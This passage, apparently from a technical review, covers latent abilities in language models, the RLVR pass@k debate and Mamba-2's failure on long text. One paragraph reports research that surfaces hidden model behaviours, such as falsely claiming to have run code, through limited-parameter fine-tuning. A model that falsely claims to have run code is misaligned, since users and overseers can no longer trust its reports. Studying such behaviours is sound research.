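The size of the gain is less certain. Elsewhere in the same paper, the untrained model's score on GSM8K is 88.2%, which would leave 13 numbers responsible for a gain of under 4 points instead of 15. The evidence from a group of six mathematics tests, most of them harder, is more persuasive. There the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers, against 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so the tiny change recovered about two thirds of the gap. (Morris and colleagues took the scores at both ends of that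 gap from another group's work.)

The number of parameters that must be trained also depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on sample solutions brought the same model to only 83% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters, and to 84% with 120. The model started with the same abilities, so the need for a larger change comes from the supervised training. Morris and colleagues propose that a sample solution makes the model absorb all its wording, including irrelevant details, while a reward indicates only whether an attempt was right. A large change to the weights is therefore poor evidence that the model acquired a new ability. A small change also doesn't show which ability was latent. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for the same performance, but Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Some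 of what training brought out could be memory of those problems.

### Models with and without the relevant knowledge

*Bits That Count* (2026) varies what a model knows before fine-tuning and measures EDL, the number of reusable bits the model takes from its training data. The experiments covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning in several model families. When the ability was latent, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large share of a model's best performance.

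A comparison between tasks proves little on its own, because a task that needs few bits might simply be easy. The paper therefore adds controlled experiments, and finds that the two EDL patterns differ because of whether the model has relevant knowledge of the task. Such experiments are the strongest evidence available for EDL as a measure of elicitation. The equivalent experiment for length generalisation would give the same post-training to two models that differ only in whether pretraining equipped them for long text.

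Prior knowledge can also vary from fact to fact within one model. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned language models on entries from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. Latent knowledge of an entry predicted how quickly a model learned it, as well as the limited improvement on entries left out of training. Models also got worse on some entries they had previously got right, more often when those entries were missing from the training data.

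*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned different sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the same 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The version with 32 billion weights gained much of the performance of a reasoning model, while those with 1.5 and 7 billion improved little or got worse. The large model may already have had the ability, since the 29 examples clearly did not contain all of it, or it may just have been better at learning from few examples. The small models did get better at predicting held-out solutions, but as with perplexity on long texts, this improvement came without the ability it was supposed to indicate.

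Ward, Riechers and Shai found that the change needed in the large model is also simple in form. They trained a rank-1 adapter, an add-on that alters each weight matrix along a single direction, and recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor to the relearning experiments of 2023. It uses large public models with hidden behaviours that nobody deliberately trained into them. Kane and colleagues chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B because an earlier, very large search had found prompts that make it falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. They fine-tuned the model on blatant examples of each behaviour, training only a random fraction of an adapter's weights, and divided the resulting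 score by the score from training the whole adapter. When they trained 5% of the weights, this ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

Training the whole adapter removed the difference, because the model then learned all three behaviours. When too small a fraction was trained, it learned none. The test is informative because it restricts training to a fraction of the adapter. The post-training of Mamba-2 had no such restriction, so its success after 100 steps is compatible with a latent ability but doesn't provide this kind of evidence for one.

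Kane and colleagues also measured tendency, which is slightly different from ability. Gemma3-27b-it, a Google model that tends to express apparent distress in long conversations, readily learned to do so with only 5% of the adapter in training. It needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek, a language it can already write. A model can therefore be slow to adopt a new habit even when it already has the ability. The fractions also varied between tests. When Kane and colleagues compared Gemma with two other models, it needed 15% to 25% to learn to express apparent distress.

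### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives a model no example answers, only scores for its own attempts. If reinforcement learning can still create abilities, then ordinary next-token training, which supplies the right token at every position, surely can too.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If training only makes existing solutions more common, pass@1 should rise, but the base model should catch up at large k. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025 for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers (RLVR). According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), this training often raised pass@1 but did not raise pass@k at large k, and sometimes lowered it. Later in 2025, the ProRL team, which trained for much longer, reported gains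 beyond the base model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that ProRL kept expanding what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and on some tasks unlike those in training, but reached a plateau on others. The comparison can depend heavily on k. When Wu and colleagues tested ProRL on graph colouring, its large lead at one attempt vanished at 2,048 attempts.

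Much of the work from 2026 supports Yue and colleagues on mathematics. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026) compared four base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, and found that the correct answers the trained versions newly produced were already within reach of the base models. In one pair, training raised the share of 300 questions answered correctly from 55.0% to 69.7%, but the share with at least one correct answer in 200 samples fell from 96.0% to 82.7%, a loss of 40 questions. In another pair, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 80.3%, while the share with a correct answer among the samples barely changed. How often the base model produced an answer also predicted whether the trained model would produce it.

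*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning improves results in physics and competition mathematics. Each attempt had a token limit, and an attempt that ran out before reaching an answer counted as wrong. Part of the gain came from the trained model finishing within the limit, and the base model closed most of that gap when given more tokens. Where the limit was not a problem, the gain was mostly greater reliability, and the trained model rarely solved problems that the base model had failed in all eight tries.

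Eight tries is a lenient standard for calling a solution new, because a base model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. Some of the few apparently new solutions must therefore be luck. The paper also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. In a random sample of the new solution steps that a human had confirmed, nine out of ten also appeared in the base model's attempts. However, the paper's headline figure for new solutions subtracts the problems that only the base model solved, so losses could hide real gains.

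*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports that once a model has solved a problem in some of its attempts, further training on that problem adds almost nothing to pass@256 and can do harm by making the model's answers too uniform. Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even if the model gains new abilities on the hardest problems. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on two benchmarks. However, the base model might have solved some of these problems with more attempts.

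The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to the same pretrained model with and without a supervised stage in between. With the supervised stage, pass@1 on GSM8K rose and pass@32 fell, as Yue and colleagues had described. Without it, both rose. Part of the apparent limit of reinforcement learning may therefore come from the supervised training that usually precedes it. But 32 attempts per problem could easily miss problems that the base model solves only rarely.

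If the base model has an ability but uses it unreliably, the trained model's lead should close as the number of attempts, k, grows. The trend across k is therefore more informative than the gap at any single value. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai (2026) found that the lead instead widened with k for models that use tools over several rounds, on tasks that required combining several steps. Supervised fine-tuning on matching data made the model worse on the same tasks, so Zhai credits the model's own exploration for the gain. The base model could still catch up with more attempts than the experiment allowed, but within any practical budget, the trained model has acquired a new ability by the standard of accessible support.

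The way steps combine may reconcile the two sides. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small sub-tasks it can already solve, which lets it build long solutions that the base model lacked. In the earlier example of a ten-step solution, raising the chance of getting each step right from 10% to 90% would raise the chance of a complete solution from one in ten billion to 35%. Every step was latent beforehand, so whether this counts as elicitation depends on whether "ability" refers to the individual steps or the whole solution.

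A model can also learn to solve a problem without first solving it by chance. If every attempt fails, a pass/fail reward is the same for all of them and the model has nothing to learn from. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues in which models learned problems with an initial pass@k of zero, provided that the rewards were fine-grained enough to credit partial progress.

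Studies of what changes inside the models have not settled the dispute. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes the final distribution of outputs but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), however, identifies 13 internal features that training seems to build from scratch. One responds to the standard phrase that announces a final answer, and another to the words "we can write" before an equation. These two may be new, but they look more like habits of presentation than new mathematics. A third, which responds to headings that break a problem into parts, is a better candidate for a change in how the model reasons.

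## Why Mamba models fail beyond their training length

Beyond their training length, the released Mamba-2 models lose track of distant tokens, predict ordinary text badly, and miss even passkeys close to the question. Reading a long text therefore somehow makes them worse at using the part they have just read.

Chen and colleagues found that the first-generation Mamba models fail at passkey retrieval in a similar way to Mamba-2, while the recurrent models RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 fail less severely. Among the Mamba-2 models, the larger ones do worse on long text. But some state-space models largely avoid the problem. When Lahoti and colleagues tested models with 1.5 billion weights on held-out web text, Mamba-2's predictions got worse at longer lengths, while Mamba-3 kept predicting well. Both models have a state of fixed size, so the fixed size can't be the whole explanation.

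### The disputed training length

The original papers support the training length of 2,048 tokens that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu give, rather than Chen and colleagues' 8,000. Dao and Gu write that they followed the same setup as for the first Mamba, and Gu and Dao give that model's training length as 2,048. (Gu and Dao also ran some smaller experiments at 8,000 tokens, which may be where the other figure comes from.)

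Chen and colleagues treat their results at 8,000 tokens as behaviour within the training length, but 8,000 tokens is probably four times that length.

### The unexplored states hypothesis

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu start from the fact that a recurrent model's output depends on only two things, the current input and the state:

y_t = f(x_t, h_t)

Since f is the same at every position, a model that predicts well at position 1,000 and badly at position 10,000 must be receiving different inputs or states. In ordinary text, the mix of tokens is much the same at both positions, so the difference must be in the state.

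Let D_t be the distribution of the state at position t over many texts. A model trained on sequences of length T, always starting from a zero state, is trained only on states from D_0 to D_(T−1). If later distributions resemble these, f should keep working, but training doesn't guarantee this if they differ. The unexplored states hypothesis is that recurrent models fail on long text because they are trained on only some of the attainable states and, with enough training, overfit to those states.

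The state might keep changing beyond the training length if the retention strength is very close to 1. Suppose a head adds 1 to its state at every token. With a steady retention strength of 0.99, the state levels off at about 100 within a few hundred tokens, so it reaches its final value many times in training. With a retention strength of 0.9999, the limit is 10,000, but the state is only 1,852 after 2,048 tokens and 5,592 after 8,192. If the model were trained on 2,048-token sequences, the state would never reach most of that range during training.

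Real states do grow past the training length. In the Mamba-2 model with 130 million weights, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that the standard deviation of the state's values almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, measured the state norm (the square root of the sum of the squared values) in each layer of the 1.3-billion-weight model. The largest norms were:

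| Text | 2K tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofPile (mathematics) | 175 | 893 | 1,331 | 1,142 | 1,158 |
| PG19 (books) | 161 | 166 | 876 | 1,241 | 1,243 |

On mathematical text the norm jumps fivefold between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, which would be surprising in a model that had trained on 8,000-token sequences. On books the jump comes later, so the jump depends on the kind of text as well as its length. In both cases the norm then roughly levels off. If the rest of the state's distribution settles too, a model that learned to handle states at 16,000 tokens might also handle those at 64,000. Lu and colleagues trace the norm's growth to the eigenvalues of the state-transition matrix, which depend on the fixed number a in each head's retention strength.

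Only some heads are responsible for the drift. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu plotted the heads that varied most over time and report that most of the others do not drift this way. They also argue that large states are not harmful in themselves, because their post-trained model has a larger state than the original at almost every position and still predicts long text well. They consider the important difference to be that its state stays about the same size after position 2,048.

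The hypothesis does not specify how much change a model can tolerate. Most of the Mamba-2 models could still retrieve passkeys at 8,000 tokens, a length at which the states in the table were already several times larger. The passkey tests and the state measurements used different texts, but unfamiliar states evidently do not always cause immediate failure.

### Effective Remembrance

To find out which tokens influence a failing model, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compare its prediction from a whole text with its prediction after they cut off the beginning. They call the difference Effective Remembrance:

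EffRem_T(t) = d( q(· | x_0, …, x_T), q(· | x_t, …, x_T) )

Here q is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, and the second prediction leaves out the first t tokens. The distance d is normally the total variation, which adds up the differences over the vocabulary and halves the result:

TV(q, q′) = ½ Σ_v |q(v) − q′(v)|

Suppose the vocabulary has three words. The model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from the whole text, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 from the shortened text. The total variation is then ½ (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2. A value of 0 means the missing tokens made no difference, and 1 is the maximum.

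For ordinary text, the curve should stay near 0 while t is small, because removing tokens from thousands of positions back should barely change the model's prediction of the next word. It should rise towards 1 as t approaches T and little text remains. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu set T to 8,192 for the Mamba models. The original 1.3-billion-weight Mamba-2 model had high values even at small t, so cutting only the opening of the text changed its prediction greatly. Two other ways of comparing the probabilities gave similarly shaped curves.

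They conclude that the failing models depend too much on the first tokens and have overfitted to the states that arise early in a sequence, when there is no earlier context. A high value can also come from a model correctly recalling a name from the first page, but here it accompanies very poor predictions.

The curves could also have another cause. Even without the opening tokens, the model reads thousands of tokens more than its training length, so both predictions come from unfamiliar states. The opening tokens may still be strongly present in the state, or the model may respond so erratically to unfamiliar states that a faint trace of those tokens is enough to change its output. Effective Remembrance compares only outputs, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

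### The over-retention account

Chen and colleagues argue for the first possibility: the models never learned to forget. Their argument begins by writing the state as a weighted sum of everything the model has read:

h_t = Σ α_(i:t) B_i x_i, for i = 1 to t

The weight α_(i:t) is the product of the retention strengths of all tokens after i, up to t. B_i works like an address at which the model writes x_i. To recover what it wrote at token s, the model reads with a C_t that matches B_s, which gives

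y_t = α_(s:t) (C_t B_s) x_s + Σ_(i≠s) α_(i:t) (C_t B_i) x_i

The first term is the item to be retrieved. The second is the retrieval error, which is everything else the same reading picks up. This error disappears if all the addresses are perpendicular to one another, because C_t B_i is then 0 for every other item. But an address in Mamba-2 has 128 components, so at most 128 directions can be mutually perpendicular, and beyond 128 tokens some addresses must overlap.

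As a rough guide, suppose a head forgot nothing and wrote every token with equal strength at a random address. After n tokens, the error would typically be √(n/128) times the size of the wanted item, which is 4 times at 2,048 tokens, 8 times at 8,192 and about 23 times at 65,536. A trained model can keep the error much smaller by writing unimportant tokens weakly. It can also forget, which shrinks the weights of old tokens and stops the error from growing indefinitely.

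Some heads hardly forget at all. Chen and colleagues examined the first eight heads of layer 38 and found that three still kept more than 0.997 of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. If retention continues at the same average rate, 64,000 tokens amount to eight such stretches, and the share left is

0.997^8 ≈ 0.976

Even after a million tokens, about 69% would remain. At 64,000 tokens, such a head gives the oldest token almost the same weight as the newest, so a recent passkey has little advantage over the filler before it. Other heads do forget, but a layer adds its heads' outputs, so a few heads that barely forget could distort the result.

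The heads' behaviour is easier to explain given the training length of 2,048 tokens, over which they lose less than 0.1% of a token's contribution. Losing slightly more or less would hardly affect the training loss. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting to "state overparameterization", meaning that the state is so large for the training length that the model can do well without clearing it. The 370-million-weight model's state holds 12.9 million numbers, while 2,048 tokens carry only about 6,200 bits that the model could not have predicted, based on the perplexity of 8.21 that Dao and Gu measured.

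Chen and colleagues also examined the recurrent state of the 370-million-weight model as it processed a text containing only line breaks. The mean and variance of some heads changed sharply at long lengths, and in the head they examined most closely, a few outlier channels accounted for most of the growth. A separate short-term memory, which gives each layer direct access to the last four tokens, stayed much more stable, so the fault lies in the recurrent state.

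Line breaks are an extreme case, because identical inputs keep pushing the state in the same direction, but Chen and colleagues report similar behaviour on other text. The line-break result also reveals a weakness in the idea that too much information overloads the memory, because a page of line breaks contains almost no information, and neither does the repeated filler in passkey tests. The state seems to degrade as many contributions accumulate, whether or not they contain new information.

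### Evidence of too much forgetting

In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite diagnosis. They studied the first-generation Mamba model with 130 million weights and divided the channels of its state into local ones, which respond only to nearby tokens, and global ones, which reach back across the whole training length. When they extended the text from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, the reach of the global channels did not grow to match. If a channel keeps 10% of a token's contribution over 2,000 tokens, it keeps only 0.1^8, or one part in 100 million, over 16,000.

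This explains why a model might lose a distant fact, but not why its predictions of ordinary text get worse. How much a channel retains of a token 500 positions back depends on the 500 tokens since then, not on how much text came before it. If all of a model's channels faded in this way, it could have length robustness without length generalisation. Something must build up as the text gets longer to cause the sharp rise in perplexity. The two diagnoses can both be right if some channels forget too quickly and others too slowly.

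### Where the two main accounts differ

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu say their hypothesis builds on Chen and colleagues' work, and the two accounts overlap a good deal. Both groups argue that the models overfit to short sequences, and both accounts fit the finding that failures become more likely as training sequences get shorter and training gets longer. The state of a head that barely forgets also keeps changing past the training length, so over-retention may be the main way Mamba-2 reaches unexplored states.

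*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) complicates the view that Mamba models fail on longer inputs because of overfitting, since it found that two common methods of preventing overfitting had opposite effects. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved Mamba-2's performance beyond its training length, while weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at every step, made it worse. Dao and Gu trained the released models with weight decay and without dropout, which was the worse choice in both cases.

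The accounts differ on whether retaining old tokens itself causes the failure. Chen and colleagues argue that a model must forget them to keep the retrieval error small. Under the unexplored states hypothesis, a model could retain much of its past input as long as it had trained on the resulting states. The post-trained models partly support both views. Their states are larger, so size alone is not harmful, but they also depend less on distant tokens, as one would expect if they had learned to forget.

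They also make different predictions about short training sequences. Chen and colleagues propose that a model learns to forget only if its training length exceeds a threshold that depends on the size of its state. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu expect short sequences to be enough if each starts from a state typical of long text. Since post-training on 2,048-token sequences worked, the threshold cannot be a strict limit on sequence length. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Chen and colleagues also carried the state over between training sequences, usually across 12 of them. Their models were therefore trained on states from texts much longer than the nominal training length.

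### Whether the needed ability is already present

If the unexplored states hypothesis is right, training never adjusted the original weights to predict from the states that long texts produce. Learning to predict from those states could count as acquiring a new capability. But most heads remain stable and the model's knowledge of English is intact, so the model may lack only a correction to a few heads.

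On the over-retention account, the released weights don't forget enough because some heads keep the retention strength too high. Chen and colleagues found that a Mamba-2 model forgets well early in pretraining and gradually stops, so post-training that lowers the retention strength might revive an old ability rather than teach a new one, much as the small transformers that had stopped counting the letter *a* soon relearned it. A control would be hard to build because, if models learn to forget before the rest of training, there may be no trained model that never had the ability.

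Changing the state without changing the weights gives more direct evidence. When Chen and colleagues made Mamba-2 forget more without further training, its predictions on long text improved. The same weights could evidently make better use of recent text once an outside intervention cleared the state, so at least part of the model's length robustness was latent.

For full length generalisation, a model has to use distant information reliably, which means keeping the few old tokens that matter and discarding the rest. The heads that keep 0.997 of a token can already carry information far beyond 2,048 tokens, but the model can make little use of it if the retrieval error hides it. Forced forgetting reduces that error, but it does so by weakening all old tokens, including any the model will need later.

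## How pretraining creates and destroys length generalisation

Two Mamba-2 models with the same design can behave very differently on long text, depending on the length of their training sequences, the amount of training, and the state from which each sequence starts. Some models handle long text early in pretraining but fail at it later, so brief post-training might restore an ability they once had.

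### Training length and model size

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained recurrent models with 45 to 125 million weights from scratch, using a range of training lengths. Some were Mamba-2 models, and others used gated linear attention, a related design with a fixed-size state. When the training length was too short, perplexity rose sharply at later positions. Longer training sequences prevented this, but larger models needed longer ones.

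Longer training does not explain why the larger models failed, since the largest was trained on only 200 tokens per parameter and the smallest on 500. More training makes failure more likely, so the gap between small and large models would probably have been wider if they had all been trained on the same number of tokens per parameter.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Mamba-2 models with 130 million and 370 million weights. Each model predicted long text much better once its training length passed a threshold.

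### Losing the ability with more training

Developers often describe the amount of training relative to DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling laws. These laws estimate how best to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per weight. Most developers use far more, because extra text keeps improving a small model and small models are cheaper to run.

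For a model with 85 million weights, the Chinchilla rule gives 1.7 billion training tokens. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained a Mamba-2 model of that size on 1,024-token sequences for 34 billion tokens, 20 times the Chinchilla amount, and tested copies saved during training. Copies saved up to about 13 billion tokens, or 7.5 times the Chinchilla amount, made good predictions beyond position 1,024, but later copies failed there.

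The figure of 7.5 is not a general limit. Lahoti and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-weight Mamba-2 model on 100 billion tokens, only 3.3 times the Chinchilla amount, and its predictions still got worse beyond the training length. The public Mamba-2 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 12 times the Chinchilla amount for the model with 1.3 billion weights and 115 times for the one with 130 million.

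Chen and colleagues saw a similar decline in passkey retrieval. They trained a Mamba-2 model with 370 million weights on 512-token sequences and tested it at intervals. As training went on, the model got better at finding passkeys in texts shorter than 512 tokens but slowly got worse in longer ones. The loss covered only the first 512 positions, so training could not penalise the decline. They attribute it to over-retention, with the model forgetting less and less as training continued.

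Length generalisation depends on the learning-rate schedule as well as on how long the model is trained. Training usually starts with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its peak. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained a Mamba-2 model with 45 million weights twice, once with a warm-up lasting 10% of the run and once with a warm-up lasting 25%. The longer warm-up made predictions worse beyond the training length.

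Transformers can lose length generalisation too, so a fixed-size state cannot be the only cause. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* trained transformers with 400 million weights on 2,000-token sequences, using a position encoding chosen because it works well on longer text. It then tested them at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens on RULER, a set of retrieval and related tasks. With weight decay, performance on long text peaked after roughly 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, it peaked at 44,000 steps with a RULER score 55% higher, but by the end of training the score had fallen to almost half its maximum.

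An early copy of a model may have a flat perplexity curve partly because it has not yet learned to use much context, so comparing its curve with a late copy's can be misleading. The RULER scores rule out that explanation for the transformers, because they measure success at the task itself and were lower for the late copies.

### Whether a lost ability is latent

An ability that a model once had is not necessarily latent, because later training may have overwritten the weights that supported it. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, some small transformers relearned to count the letter *a* much faster than others, so the ability may have stayed latent in some models and been overwritten in others.

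It also matters which ability the model lost. If Chen and colleagues are right that the early model keeps only recent tokens, reviving that behaviour would restore length robustness but not length generalisation. The late model may even be closer to full length generalisation in one respect, since it has learned to retain distant tokens.

Dropout provides some evidence that the loss is reversible. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* continued pretraining a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion weights for 0.5 billion tokens, using dropout. The model could then extrapolate to texts at least four times as long as before on RULER and on HELMET, another set of long-text tasks. Dropout supplies no information about long texts, so it seems more likely to have weakened a harmful specialisation than to have taught the model a method for reading them. But this training used twice as much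 text as the 500-step run on the public Mamba-2 models, and a model can learn new things from that much text.

A more direct test would be to apply the same post-training to several checkpoints of one model, saved at different times after the failure appeared, and compare how fast they recover. The results would be easier to interpret than the recovery time of a single finished model. A checkpoint trained on 20 times the Chinchilla amount of data should recover about as fast as one trained on 10 times if the ability survives later training, and more slowly if pretraining gradually erases it.

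### The forgetting threshold

Chen and colleagues then estimated how long training sequences must be for a model to learn to forget. They trained Mamba-2 models of several sizes on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and tested each model on 128 texts of a million tokens each. A model passed if its loss, averaged over the texts, never exceeded twice its maximum within the training length.

The shortest training length that passed grew in a straight line with the size of the state:

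T_forget = 5.172 N_S − 4.469

N_S, the number of values in the state, must be in millions, and T_forget, the threshold, must be in thousands of tokens. The model with 370 million weights has a state of 12.9 million values, which gives a threshold of about 62,000 tokens. If T_forget were in single tokens, the threshold would be 62, but that model fails on long text even after training on sequences of 2,048. A companion formula for the longest text in which a model can find a passkey supports the same units. It gives 258,000 tokens for this model, and Chen and colleagues report near-perfect retrieval at 256,000.

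With these units, the formula gives the following thresholds:

| Weights in the model | Values in the state | Threshold from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 36 million | 0.8 million | −300 tokens |
| 47 million | 1.6 million | 3,800 tokens |
| 85 million | 2.4 million | 7,900 tokens |
| 130 million | 4.8 million | 20,400 tokens |
| 370 million | 12.9 million | 62,200 tokens |
| 780 million | 19.3 million | 95,400 tokens |

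The negative value shows that the line cannot hold for very small states. The largest model is outside the fitted range, which ends at 370 million weights. The formula predicts a threshold of about 95,000 tokens for this model, some 47 times the length on which Dao and Gu trained it. Chen and colleagues report that it generalised poorly at training lengths below 128,000 tokens, and they lacked the resources to train it on anything longer. Their result would contradict the formula if the model failed at a training length of 100,000 tokens, but not if they tried only lengths below the predicted threshold, such as 64,000.

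The fit is very close (R² above 0.999), but it uses at most five models. Models with larger states also had more weights, so either could explain the higher threshold. The three largest models were also initialised from the public ones, while the smaller ones were trained from scratch.

Chen and colleagues state that a model learns to forget if and only if its training length exceeds the threshold. Their own 370-million-parameter model contradicts this, since it retrieved passkeys from texts longer than 512 tokens before further training spoiled the ability. The 85-million-parameter model of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also contradicts it. The formula puts the threshold for that size at 7,900 tokens, yet the model predicted well past its training length of 1,024 until it had trained on about 13 billion tokens. The threshold is better understood as the training length needed to keep the ability through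 long training, and it would probably change with the amount of training.

The public models succeeded after post-training on 2,048-token sequences, far below their thresholds, perhaps partly because the tests differed. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu checked predictions up to 128,000 tokens, while Chen and colleagues required a model to pass their test up to a million. But Chen and colleagues' test is lenient about loss, which can rise to twice its peak within the training length. Doubling the loss squares the perplexity, so a model whose perplexity peaked at 20 within the training length could reach 400 and still pass.

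### Why a zero starting state leads to extrapolation

A different explanation for the effect of training length comes from Wang (2024), in *LongSSM*, who blames the practice of starting every training sequence from a state of zero. Wang first argues that good prediction at any length is possible in principle, because extra context cannot, on average, make the next token harder for an ideal model to predict. (The paper also concludes that the ideal model's uncertainty shrinks to zero, which does not follow. Ordinary text stays partly unpredictable however much of it one has read.)

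The main argument uses a simplified model with one linear layer, in which the right output at time t is a weighted sum of all past inputs:

y_t = ∫ ρ(s) x_(t−s) ds, for s from 0 to ∞

The memory function ρ(s) gives the weight that an input should have when it is s steps old. A state-space model can only approximate this function. In the simplest case, where each entry of the state fades at its own fixed rate λ_k, the approximation is a sum of exponentials:

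ρ̂(s) = Σ c_k e^(−λ_k s)

If every training sequence has length T and starts from zero, the model never encounters an input older than T. Training can therefore correct ρ̂(s) only for ages from 0 to T. On a longer text of length t, the model also needs the right weights for ages between T and t, and the error there can be as large as

∫ |ρ(s) − ρ̂(s)| ds, for s from T to t

The link with polynomials comes from substituting u = e^(−s). Each exponential e^(−λ_k s) then becomes a power of u, so the model's memory function is

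Σ c_k u^(λ_k)

This is a polynomial in u, except that the exponents need not be whole numbers. Training fits it for values of u between e^(−T) and 1, but longer texts require values closer to zero. Polynomials fitted on one interval are unreliable outside it, because many different curves that nearly match on the interval can diverge beyond it.

Suppose, for example, that a model has learned the memory function

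ρ̂(s) = 100 e^(−0.00001 s) − 99 e^(−0.000011 s)

Its two large terms almost cancel within a training length of 2,048, where the weight rises only from 1 to 1.18. At an age of 100,000 they cancel less closely and the weight is 3.8, so the model gives an input that old more than three times as much influence as a new one. If the right weight was always 1, training at 2,048 tokens would have had only a small error to correct.

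On this theory, a larger model does not help, because it has more terms to combine and so more ways to fit the training range but fail beyond it. Wang tested this on Wikipedia text with S5, a state-space model that predates Mamba. As the models grew, the training length they needed to generalise rose from 64 to 256 and then to 1,024 tokens. Wang expected that 2,048 tokens would not be enough for large models, and the public Mamba-2 models match this prediction.

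The theory doesn't fully cover Mamba because it assumes fixed rates of fading, whereas Mamba computes its retention strength separately for each token. With fixed rates, every term eventually fades, so the theory explains why distant inputs get the wrong weight more easily than it explains why states grow, as measured in Mamba-2. The S5 experiments show the same dependence on size and training length in real, multi-layer models, but they don't show that polynomial extrapolation causes it.

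The proposed remedy is to present the text in its original order and start each training sequence from the previous one's final state. Each update still backpropagates only through the current short sequence. But the state now contains traces of inputs from far more than T steps earlier, so the model is trained on such old inputs and no longer has to extrapolate to them.

With carried-over states, an S5 model with 30 million parameters trained on 16-token sequences and gave stable predictions on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, about 2,000 times the training length. A Mamba model of the same size trained on 32-token sequences and also reached 32,768, while a version that started from zero states had trouble beyond 1,024. A larger Mamba model, with 180 million parameters, did better when trained with carried-over states on 16-token sequences than with zero states on 32-token sequences.

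These models use the states they carry over. When Wang shuffled the test text so that each passage began from the state left by an unrelated one, the Mamba model trained on carried-over states did worse, while the zero-start model was almost unaffected. Using earlier text in this way goes beyond length robustness, but the training length was only 32 tokens, so even information from the previous paragraph counts as distant. Wang did not test whether the models could retrieve a fact from 30,000 tokens back.

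Carried-over states also made training unstable in an S5 model with 140 million weights, under the same settings that worked with zero states. Wang's models trained with carried-over states from the start, so their success shows that an architecture can acquire length generalisation from very short sequences, but it provides no evidence that a model pretrained from zero states has the latent ability.

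### Strategies tied to the training length

*Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about what Mamba learns, using a task that makes its memory visible. The researchers gave small first-generation Mamba models random patches of a handwritten character, each with its position. The models then had to fill in the image at any requested position. Requesting every position at once showed the whole picture that a model could recover from its state at that moment.

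The models trained on from one patch to a maximum, usually 1,024. Their reconstructions were best at about twice the maximum, since more patches reveal more of the image. At around four times the maximum, the reconstructions collapsed, and they soon became worse than using the average patch everywhere. Deeper models produced better reconstructions but collapsed at the same point.

State size did not affect the point of collapse either, so Rathjens and colleagues could not reproduce the effect that Chen and colleagues reported. This is weaker evidence against the threshold formula than it sounds, because the models were tiny first-generation ones. A single character also contains far less information than a long text, so even a small state may have had room to spare.

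In the most revealing experiment, models had to reproduce only patches they had already seen. Models trained on short sequences did this accurately at once but got worse as they read on. Models trained on longer sequences were less accurate at first and improved later, even on patches they had read near the beginning. The information about those early patches must already have been in the state before the models could use it. Rathjens and colleagues conclude that Mamba adjusts its pace to the sequence lengths it was trained on, rather than learning one method that works at any length.

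Three variations support this conclusion. A model trained only on 512 to 1,024 patches did slightly better in that range and failed more sharply outside it. Another, trained on up to 65,536 patches, did much better on long sequences and worse on short ones. A third received the sequence length in advance. This improved its reconstructions within the training range but worsened its generalisation beyond that range.

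If language models behave the same way, the finding weakens the case for a latent ability. A model whose processing is timed for 2,048 tokens has no ready-made method for 100,000, so post-training would have to change the timing, though the change might be small. Sequences of image patches also differ from text, because their order carries no meaning and every patch describes the same picture.

The kind of input also matters in this task. When the researchers added more requests for image positions instead of more patches, performance held until about 16 times the training length. They suggest that requests are easier to process because they add no new information to the state. Transformers did not collapse on longer sequences in the same task, probably because positions in the image, unlike positions in a text, stay within the range covered in training.

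### How much depends on the architecture

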